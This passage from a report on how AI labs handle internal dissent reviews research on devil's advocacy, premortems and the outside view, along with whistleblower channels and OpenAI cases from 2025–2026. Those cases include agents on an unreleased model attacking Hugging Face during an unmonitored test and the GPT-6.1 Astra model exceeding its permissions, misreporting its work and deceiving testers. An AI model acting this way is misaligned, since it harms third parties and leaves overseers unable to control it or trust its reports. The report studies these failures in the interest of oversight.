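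Hindsight also distorts how people judge past decisions about risk. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an event's outcome consider it more predictable than people who don't. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect on a decision about whether a city should take a precaution against a river flood. About three quarters of the participants who had to decide in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who were told that a flood had happened judged the city negligent for not taking the same precaution.

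Caution looks foolish when no harm follows. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse, and little misuse came to light. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" in its 2025 description of the episode. He argued that the caution had been reasonable given what people knew in 2019, even if an immediate release would probably have done no harm. A lab that counts such episodes as mistakes will demand more evidence of danger before it holds back the next model.

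Hindsight affects how the cases from 2025 and 2026 look to different degrees. It matters most for the alert of 27 June, which looks ominous mainly because of what followed. It matters somewhat for the testers' unease about GPT-4o, since testers may feel that something is slightly off before many harmless launches. It matters less for the two employees' e-mails, which described a specific gap. The executives replied before anybody knew the outcome, and their reply would have been poor even if no attack had followed. Hindsight has no bearing on the 29 days before OpenAI told Australia, because OpenAI already knew about the breach.

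A fair test of how labs treat warnings would sample warnings rather than accidents. Investigators could draw 100 at random from a lab's e-mails, alerts and launch reviews, including those that came to nothing. They could then tell experienced outsiders exactly what the decision-makers knew that day, but not the outcome, and ask what they would have done. If the outsiders would have stopped three times as often as the lab did, the lab was demanding too much evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could supply some of the material if the company records each alert, what the responders decided, and why.

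## What experiments show about structured dissent

The two OpenAI employees who worried about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach had to email senior executives on their own initiative. Under structured dissent, someone would have had the job of objecting, or everyone would have had to look for objections, before the tests began. Researchers have compared ways to structure dissent for decades.

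| Technique | What the group does | Error it should correct |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Assigns someone to attack the plan, whatever that person really thinks | Agreeing before anyone has tested the plan |
| Authentic dissent | Includes someone who really disagrees | Looking mainly for evidence that supports the favourite option |
| Dialectical inquiry | Has two teams argue for rival plans that rest on opposite assumptions | Mistaking assumptions for facts |
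| Premortem | Imagines that the plan has failed and lists the reasons | Overconfidence, and reluctance to voice doubts |
| Outside view | Forecasts from the record of similar projects | Underestimating time, cost and risk by studying only the project's own details |

Suppose a lab plans to run a four-day security test on an unreleased agent. A devil's advocate might ask who will stop the run at night, and wouldn't have to propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a second team would assume that the agent will escape, design a test around that assumption, and argue for it against the first team. In a premortem, everyone would imagine that the agent had escaped and write down how it happened. Someone taking the outside view would ask how many of the last fifty such tests had gone wrong. A manager can order people to use any of these methods. Authentic dissent can't be ordered, so the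 manager can only choose people who already disagree and let them speak.

### Assigned critics and rival plans

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan gave groups of four MBA students a business case and asked each group for a strategy. Some groups talked until they reached a consensus. In others, two members wrote a plan and the other two either criticised it (devil's advocacy) or wrote a rival plan from contrary assumptions (dialectical inquiry). Judges rated the assumptions and recommendations from both forms of conflict above those from consensus, and rated the assumptions from dialectical inquiry highest. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together. A company using structured dissent would have to weigh this drawback, because the people who argue over a launch also have to carry it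 out.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, explained the advantage by comparing the quality of each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used either form of conflict did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. Conflict seems to have helped the groups use their members' existing abilities. Structured conflict should therefore work well in a lab where somebody knows about the danger, but much less well otherwise.

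The result isn't limited to students. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) made the same comparison among fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning, and the conflict techniques again outperformed consensus. A greater weakness is that judges rated the plans but nobody carried them out. Both techniques make people state and defend their assumptions, so judges might prefer the resulting plans because they are better argued, even if they would work no better.

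Researchers have not settled whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, found that dialectical inquiry left the simulated companies in the best long-term position. Participants also liked it best, contrary to the earlier experiments. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* and found that devil's advocates led to better assumptions but slower planning. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, had already suspected that some of the disagreement came from details of the tasks, such as the order in which people received the material.

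Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. The usual alternative in this research is the "expert approach", in which people receive one recommendation that nobody challenges. That approach is easy to improve on, but it resembles a launch meeting where a team presents its own safety results and nobody else has prepared.

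Many of the early experiments also used a task in which people learn to predict a number from several clues, such as a firm's sales from three economic indicators. The experimenter knows the right answer and can easily score the accuracy of each judgement. A lab deciding whether to train a more capable model has no such answer to check against, and may not get one for years.

### Does the critic have to mean it?

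Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, suspected that an assigned critic is a poor substitute for a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how she and her colleagues tested this. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case, and learned from a first ballot that two others agreed with her on a low sum. A third person, B, either agreed or argued for a high sum. When B argued for a high sum, some participants believed B meant it, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted B's arguments so that both groups heard the same ones.

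Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had heard the devil's advocate mostly produced more support for their initial opinion, whereas those who had heard dissent that seemed sincere thought more originally. In a second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth's team counted and rated the solutions that people proposed. The experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the role, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three.

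The comparison with an advocate who privately agreed with the assigned position is the most relevant to AI labs. It suggests that appointing a company's most worried employee as its official critic could weaken her influence, since colleagues might start to treat her objections as part of her job. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that a person can't really argue with somebody who is pretending. She said that a challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

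Still, more ideas don't necessarily lead to a better decision, and a compensation case has no correct award to judge decisions against. The "sincere" dissenter was scripted too, so the experiment shows that it matters whether people believe a critic is sincere.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with a devil's advocate among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. Members of each three-person group either all favoured the same option or disagreed, and some groups had a devil's advocate. When choosing what further information to read, groups that agreed mostly picked information that supported their favoured option. A devil's advocate reduced this bias, but real disagreement reduced it more. This is better evidence about workplaces than Nemeth's, although it concerns what people chose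 to read rather than whether they decided well.

Evidence on whether groups decide correctly comes from tasks called hidden profiles, in which no member knows enough to find the right answer alone. For example, three managers might be deciding whether to launch a model. They all know the same four reasons to launch, and each knows two reasons to wait that the others don't. Each therefore favours launching, although together they know six reasons to wait. If they begin by comparing preferences, they will find that they agree and may never mention their reasons to wait.

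In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups which of four candidates to hire, with the evidence split among the members. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started with a disagreement did better, even when no member favoured the right candidate at first, because disagreement made people explain themselves. OpenAI had something like a hidden profile before the Hugging Face breach, because the teams that had seen the agents' message board and the leaders who handled the July shutdown held different pieces of the evidence.

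Outside the laboratory, disagreement has a worse record. De Dreu and Weingart note that its benefits disappear quickly as conflict becomes more intense, and their meta-analysis found that teams that argued more about their work performed worse, especially on complex tasks. In 2012, a larger meta-analysis of 116 studies by Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn found almost no overall relationship between how much teams argued about their work and how well they performed. The relationship was more positive among top management teams and where disputes about the work had not become personal. All of these findings are correlations, and teams may argue more because their project is failing.

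*Minority dissent and team innovation* (2001) reports two studies of working teams, in which teams with more dissent introduced more innovations only if their members had a large part in making decisions. If the same holds for safety, a lab that hires sceptics but makes decisions without them will gain little from their scepticism.

### The premortem

Premortems give people who have doubts an excuse to voice them. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) tells the leader to brief the team on the plan and then announce that it has failed spectacularly. Everybody spends a few minutes writing down every reason for the failure, especially those that would normally be impolitic to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the leader has a complete list. Afterwards, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

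Klein describes a premortem on software for military planners. A man who had said nothing at a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. In this case, the premortem got both him and the developers to share what they already knew.

#### The 30 per cent claim

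In support of premortems, Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He credits a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Other publications have repeated the claim, including *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), which recommends premortems to people who build AI systems.

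Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might. The certainty of the event mattered more than whether people imagined it in the past or the future. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. If one group thinks of ten ways for a launch to fail and another thinks of thirteen, all three extra reasons could be wrong.

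A longer list can still be useful, because people give too little weight to causes that aren't on the list. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which hospitality managers judged how likely various causes of a problem were. When the researchers cut the list from twelve causes to six, the managers should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other", but they moved very little of it. A premortem might therefore correct an underestimate of the danger, though listing enough far-fetched causes could lead a team to overestimate it.

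#### Does lower confidence lead to better decisions?

In the main experiment on premortems, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students proposed solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. That recovery was justified if their solutions were good, but the experiment couldn't show whether they were because nobody carried out the plan.

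*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar fall in confidence among 53 students. The standardised effect was 0.81, which means roughly that the typical person who did a premortem lost more confidence than 79 per cent of the comparison group. The plan concerned an e-mail telling students to change their passwords within five days, which is very different from training a frontier model. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no advantage in doing the exercise as a group, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

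A fall in confidence can be a poor measure of whether structured dissent has worked. Suppose a lab plans ten launches, two of which are dangerous. It puts the risk of each at 5 per cent and will cancel any it puts above 10 per cent. One exercise raises every estimate to 15 per cent, so the lab cancels all ten launches. Another raises the estimates for only the two dangerous launches, to 30 per cent, so the lab cancels only those. The average estimate rises by 10 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second. If an experiment measured only average confidence, the first exercise would appear twice as effective, even though it was less useful.

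Premortems, like a rule to stop when in doubt, may suit an optimistic lab better than an inexperienced one. A team that has never seen a monitor fail may not think of that possibility even when the leader asks them to imagine that the plan has failed.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four experiments in which 2,345 people predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining a success. But participants tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Staff at an AI lab might similarly blame an imagined disaster on hackers or a careless rival, and overlook mistakes they could make themselves,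 such as ignoring an alert.

Other results are more encouraging. Collins describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks of adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used ordinary brainstorming and others a premortem. A panel of senior academics judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and made better changes to the plan. The premortem teams were also better at spotting dangers that the real project had missed. This last result comes closest to showing foresight, but teams had four to six people, so each method can have had only about ten teams.

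In another experiment, from 2017, 52 Army cadets completed six field exercises in teams, half of them after a premortem and half after the usual military planning. After a premortem, the cadets committed fewer fouls and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, without taking longer. The experiment measured performance rather than confidence, but the exercises were short and the cadets saw their results at once.

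The longest record comes from the nuclear industry. EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. It judged the method very effective at revealing risks. However, the reviewers were practitioners who had already singled out the method as a success, and finding more risks does not show that the projects had fewer accidents.

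### The outside view

In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued for the outside view with a story about Kahneman's own mistake. He had been on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum, whose members privately estimated that they would need between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. He answered that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, and he rated this team as slightly below average. A few minutes earlier, this member's own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished about eight years later.

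The expert had relevant experience but had not used it, because he was thinking about this team's plans rather than the record of other teams. Experience alone therefore doesn't guarantee a realistic forecast, and someone has to ask for a comparison with other teams.

Suppose a lab's engineers expect to finish a new monitoring system in 6 months, and the lab wants to launch a model as soon as the system is ready. The lab could check this forecast against its last 20 monitoring projects. Five never worked, and the other 15 took an average of 14 months. Two were ready within 6 months, so the record suggests a 10 per cent chance of meeting the date and a 25 per cent chance of never having a working system.

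The engineers may know something particular to this project, so the lab shouldn't ignore their estimate. Under Kahneman and Amos Tversky's rule, if past estimates had a correlation of 0.4 with actual times, the lab would move its forecast 40 per cent of the way from the average towards the engineers' figure. That gives 14 − 0.4 × (14 − 6), or 10.8 months, if the project succeeds. The lab can either plan a later launch or decide now what it will do without the monitor.

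Governments have used this approach on large projects. From 2004 Britain's transport department told planners to add a margin to their cost estimates, based on overruns in past projects that Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had collected. For a railway, the margin was 40 per cent if planners accepted a one-in-two chance of an overrun, and 57 per cent if they accepted only a one-in-five chance. Some experimental evidence also supports the approach. In a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, volunteers who had under an hour of training, including advice to look for comparable cases, were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than untrained volunteers.

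The method fails where people can't agree on which cases are comparable. A lab estimating the chance of a catastrophe from its next model might look at solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25 of which failed in the record that Feynman used. Or it might look at nuclear power reactors, which have had severe accidents roughly once in every 4,000 years of operation. These rates differ by a factor of 160, and one is per flight while the other is per year of operation. It isn't obvious whether the equivalent for AI is a training run, a launch or a year of use.

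The lab's own launches are a more natural comparison, but they provide little information about rare disasters. If each of 30 launches had carried a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the lab would still have had about a 4 per cent chance of completing all of them without one. An optimist can point to the 30 successes, and a pessimist can reply that none of those models was as capable as the next one. They then disagree about whether the past launches are a fair comparison, so the outside view does not settle their disagreement as it was meant to.

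A lab can still account for its uncertainty about the comparison. If it thinks AI is 90 per cent likely to resemble reactors and 10 per cent likely to resemble rockets, and accepts these rates for a single launch, its estimate should be 0.9 × 1/4,000 + 0.1 × 1/25, or about 1 in 240. Nearly all of that comes from the rocket term. A team that used only the comparison it found more plausible would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 17. For ordinary questions, such as how late a safeguard will be or how often it will fail, the lab can use its own records and avoid most of this difficulty.

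### Why employees stay silent

None of these techniques can help if employees keep their worries to themselves, as many do. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85 per cent recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The sample was small, but the fears people described, such as damaging a relationship or being seen as a complainer, are familiar.

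Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defines psychological safety as a shared belief that members of a team can admit mistakes, ask questions and disagree without being humiliated or punished. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their mistakes, and that teams that did more of this learning tended to perform better. These were correlations, so success may also have made people feel safe.

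In an earlier study of hospital wards, Edmondson expected well-led nursing teams to make fewer medication errors. They reported more, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to report them. If an AI lab makes it safer to speak up, the number of problems reported should therefore rise at first. A manager who mistook this for failure might end the arrangement just as it began to work.

James Detert and Ethan Burris surveyed 3,149 employees of a restaurant chain and found that people spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to suggestions. The association was strongest among the best performers. In 2011 Detert and Edmondson described unspoken rules that keep people quiet even under a manager who has never punished anybody. One is not to challenge the boss in public. Another is not to speak up without solid data or a solution, which would silence anyone with the vague unease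 that OpenAI's testers felt about GPT-4o.

Klein's procedure relaxes both of these rules. Participants need to give only plausible reasons, not proof. The project manager, who has the most to lose, reads first and so has to criticise the plan before anybody else does. If the manager offers something trivial, such as bad weather on launch day, the others will probably understand that they should do the same.

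Fear of outsiders can be as strong as fear of the boss. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that news of a premortem may leak and weaken support for a strategy, and that participants can use the exercise to water the strategy down. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. An AI lab has similar reasons for secrecy, since a list of ways its next model could kill people would greatly help anyone suing it. But without a written list, nobody can check after an accident whether someone had predicted it.

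## Formal channels for dissent inside AI labs

By December 2026, a worried employee at a frontier lab could raise an objection with the people who review launches or, in California, with the attorney general. Most of these channels guarantee only that somebody will hear the objection. The table shows who can overrule the objection and which step each channel mainly strengthens: noticing the danger, speaking up, reaching a decision-maker, or acting on the warning.

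| Arrangement | Who can object | Who can overrule the objection | Link it strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Its members, after reading test reports | The chief executive or a delegate, subject to the board | Reaching a decision-maker |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The directors who sit on it | On releases, nobody, although the board chooses the members | Action |
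| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Any employee, anonymously | The officer and the chief executive | Speaking up and reaching a decision-maker |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its trustees | Anthropic's managers, since the trust can't block a release | Action, but slowly |
| Reporting channel under California's SB 53 | Employees who work on the most serious risks | Managers, who may not punish the employee | Speaking up |
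| Outside evaluators | Researchers whom the lab lets in | The lab | Noticing |

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the advisory group read reports on what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend a decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the framework.

The board committee has much more power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorney general of Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever done so. The power to halt releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

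At Anthropic, the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy let employees report suspected breaches anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, who decided on releases jointly with the chief executive. Complaints about the officer went to the board. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors, who can replace the chief executive. The trustees could raise concerns about a dangerous launch with the chief executive but could not forbid it. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

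Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind relies on internal councils to review its plan for dealing with a model that comes close to a dangerous capability. The council members are insiders, so the process offers no further appeal if they reject an objection.

### What California protects

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the most serious risks. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and inform their officers and directors every quarter. In court, an employee must show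 that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

Suppose a safety researcher discovers that nobody is monitoring a dangerous test. The law protects her if she tells the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not if she tells a journalist or an outside evaluator. An engineer on the billing system who noticed the same gap would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. Neither law would do much to protect someone who only felt that a model was slightly off, as OpenAI's testers did about GPT-4o.

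In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. California's law left out the independent organisation, and that gap became important in October 2026.

### Twelve companies' written commitments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these arrangements. It scores the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture, which covers the example leaders set and whether staff can safely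 speak up.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, whose job would be to check whether colleagues follow the rules. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. Most frameworks left important steps, such as a pause, to the company's discretion, with phrases like "may consider". An employee can't easily report a breach of a rule that lets managers choose whether to act.

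For each criterion, the assessment noted the best score among the twelve companies. A company that copied all the best practices would have scored 75 per cent in risk governance, against a median of 20, but only 39 per cent in risk analysis, against a median of 17. The labs therefore had most room to improve in risk governance, where they could also learn most from older industries. Inexperience would only partly explain this, since any of the companies could have read its rivals' frameworks and copied them, and some presumably did not want the constraint.

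Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment is different from a practice. They scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. A lab could therefore score nothing for speak-up culture even if its staff argue freely, because nobody wrote a commitment down, or score well with a hotline that employees are afraid to call. Some scores also depended on the researchers' judgement. They did the assessment at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

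Still, a company can easily withdraw a freedom that isn't written down. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote that they could disagree openly until then. After the dismissals, Korbak and colleagues wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Written rules can also change. In February 2026, within months of the assessment in which it scored highest, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped one of its firmest commitments, a promise to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards.

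California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, which makes the frameworks more than statements of intent. But it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a fine of that size is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The fines could also encourage companies to promise less so that they have less to violate.

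### The board dispute of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, also signed. Altman was back in charge after five days, and only one of the four directors who dismissed him kept a seat.

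Accounts differ on how far the dismissal was about danger. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that it followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. For example, the journalist Keach Hagey reported in her 2025 biography of Altman that he told the board a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the records, she found that it had approved only one.

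WilmerHale and Toner could both be right. A director who believes that a company is safe can still lack a reliable way to check. A board usually learns about dangers from the executives it is meant to oversee, so doubts about their honesty weaken its control over safety even if no product has alarmed it.

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Real authority tends to belong to whoever has the information. OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman and used it correctly, as WilmerHale accepted. But Altman knew far more about the company than the directors, and he had the loyalty of its staff and its largest investor.

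Dissent did change a decision that week, but it came from employees who wanted their chief executive back. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Many must also have admired him, or resented a board that would not explain its decision. Because the directors never gave the staff their evidence, it is hard to know whether a well-explained dismissal would have lasted, or whether no board could have removed a successful founder against the wishes of nearly all its staff.

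### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not launch its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, according to a Reuters story in Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). In the company's tests, the model had sometimes exceeded its permissions and misreported its work. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority.

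OpenAI's delay of a model over security concerns is the strongest case of a working internal channel at the company. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced, and the model had not yet caused an accident. In April 2025, by contrast, the company launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease.

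In 2025, people were uneasy about GPT-4o even though the measurements looked good, but in 2026 poor test results supported the concerns about Astra. The Astra decision therefore shows that OpenAI will cancel a launch when its own tests go badly. It doesn't show whether the company would now cancel one over a concern that nobody has managed to measure, as it had promised to do after GPT-4o.

OpenAI was also under intense outside pressure. It had spent the summer explaining what its agents had done to other people's computers, and Altman had publicly backed a slowdown two weeks earlier. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. By 2 October, OpenAI and other companies had signed a voluntary safety pledge with him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). A launch that went wrong that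 week would have been very embarrassing.

OpenAI also made only a moderate sacrifice. It gave up an improvement but still had a new flagship to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra only about four weeks earlier. Most likely, the tests identified the problem and public pressure made the company less willing to tolerate it. To separate the two effects, one would need to see how the company handled a model with similar test results when there was little public pressure and no recent predecessor on sale.

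Jain's published remarks don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, so it is unclear which of them, if either, led to the cancellation. She said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well, while applying an "extremely high bar" to what it ships. The cancellation protected customers, but the model was still a danger inside OpenAI, which could run it in its own research systems, where the summer's worst incident began.

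### Outside reviewers and three dismissals

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records. Both are independent organisations that study the risk of losing control of AI. The researchers' report revealed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), although the researchers called their investigation "brief". An accident, rather than dissent, prompted the invitation. But it is harder for a company to understate an incident when outsiders can read its records.

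On 12 September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. An evaluator with such access might have noticed in June that OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests, but the company could still have ignored her. She has an advantage over an employee because she doesn't depend on OpenAI for promotion, though she still depends on it for access.

Three weeks later, that arrangement was at the centre of a dispute. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information, which each of them disputes.

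| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he had communicated with METR | It was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Mikita Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets, and senior people knew of his work |
| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's e-mail | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes |

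The three also denied leaking a story, published on 1 September, about how hard the Astra models were to monitor. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the story had undermined their efforts to get the labs to agree on limits for unmonitorable models. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI denies this, saying in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

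*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not published the specific violations. Companies often keep such details private for legal reasons, so the silence is weak evidence either way. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, took a sensible middle position. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information OpenAI was accusing them of mishandling (quoted in 爱范儿).

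The accounts are partly compatible. Wang agrees that she opened a sensitive e-mail, and OpenAI could regard that as a violation even though she reported it. Korbak and Balesni agree that they talked to outsiders a great deal, but they say that policies for the investigation were still being written while they worked and that they followed the rules in place at the time. Without seeing the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished them for guessing wrongly about an unwritten rule or whether they broke a clear rule several times, as OpenAI says.

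Other employees will draw conclusions from the dismissals anyway. In the earlier example of how a warning leads to action, 60 per cent of those who noticed a danger spoke up, and about 17 per cent of dangers were acted on. If the dismissals reduced the first figure to 40 per cent, the second would fall to about 11 per cent, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for them. A company with good grounds therefore has its own reason to let an independent reviewer examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

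SB 53 probably does little to help the three employees. It should cover them because they worked on serious risks, but it does not name METR as a recipient for their reports. An employee has more legal protection when she reports a danger to the attorney general than when she discusses it with evaluators her company invited in.

Their letter went to OpenAI's board committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out how employees may work with independent organisations. OpenAI publicly reaffirmed its commitment to evaluators, which has some value, but Altman had already made that commitment in September, so the letter only got the company to repeat an existing decision. Clear rules for employees would better show whether OpenAI listened.

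### The public letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI, and credit Wang with coining "pacing" in this sense.

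Signing together is much safer than writing to an executive alone. A company can replace three researchers in a month, but it would struggle to replace 394, and dismissing them would show publicly that the letter had troubled its leaders. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much power they have when nearly all of them threaten to leave. The 2026 signatories made no such threat, and they asked a government, rather than their own managers, to act. They presumably thought, as most of their managers do, that no lab would slow down alone.

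The letter may well have influenced Dario Amodei, whose call for a slowdown six weeks later had the word "pace" in its title, and the rivals who backed him. A chief executive whose staff have publicly asked for restraint can call for it without fearing a revolt, and may worry about losing people if he doesn't. But both reasons Amodei gave would have existed without the letter. The Hugging Face breach probably did most to change the leaders' minds, and the letter made it easier for them to say so.

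More than a thousand employees were worried enough to sign, so the optimism critics describe can't be universal in these companies. The optimists may be concentrated among the people who make decisions, as they were at NASA. It is equally possible that the decision-makers share the worry but feel unable to act on it alone.

### Paul Christiano's seat on the board

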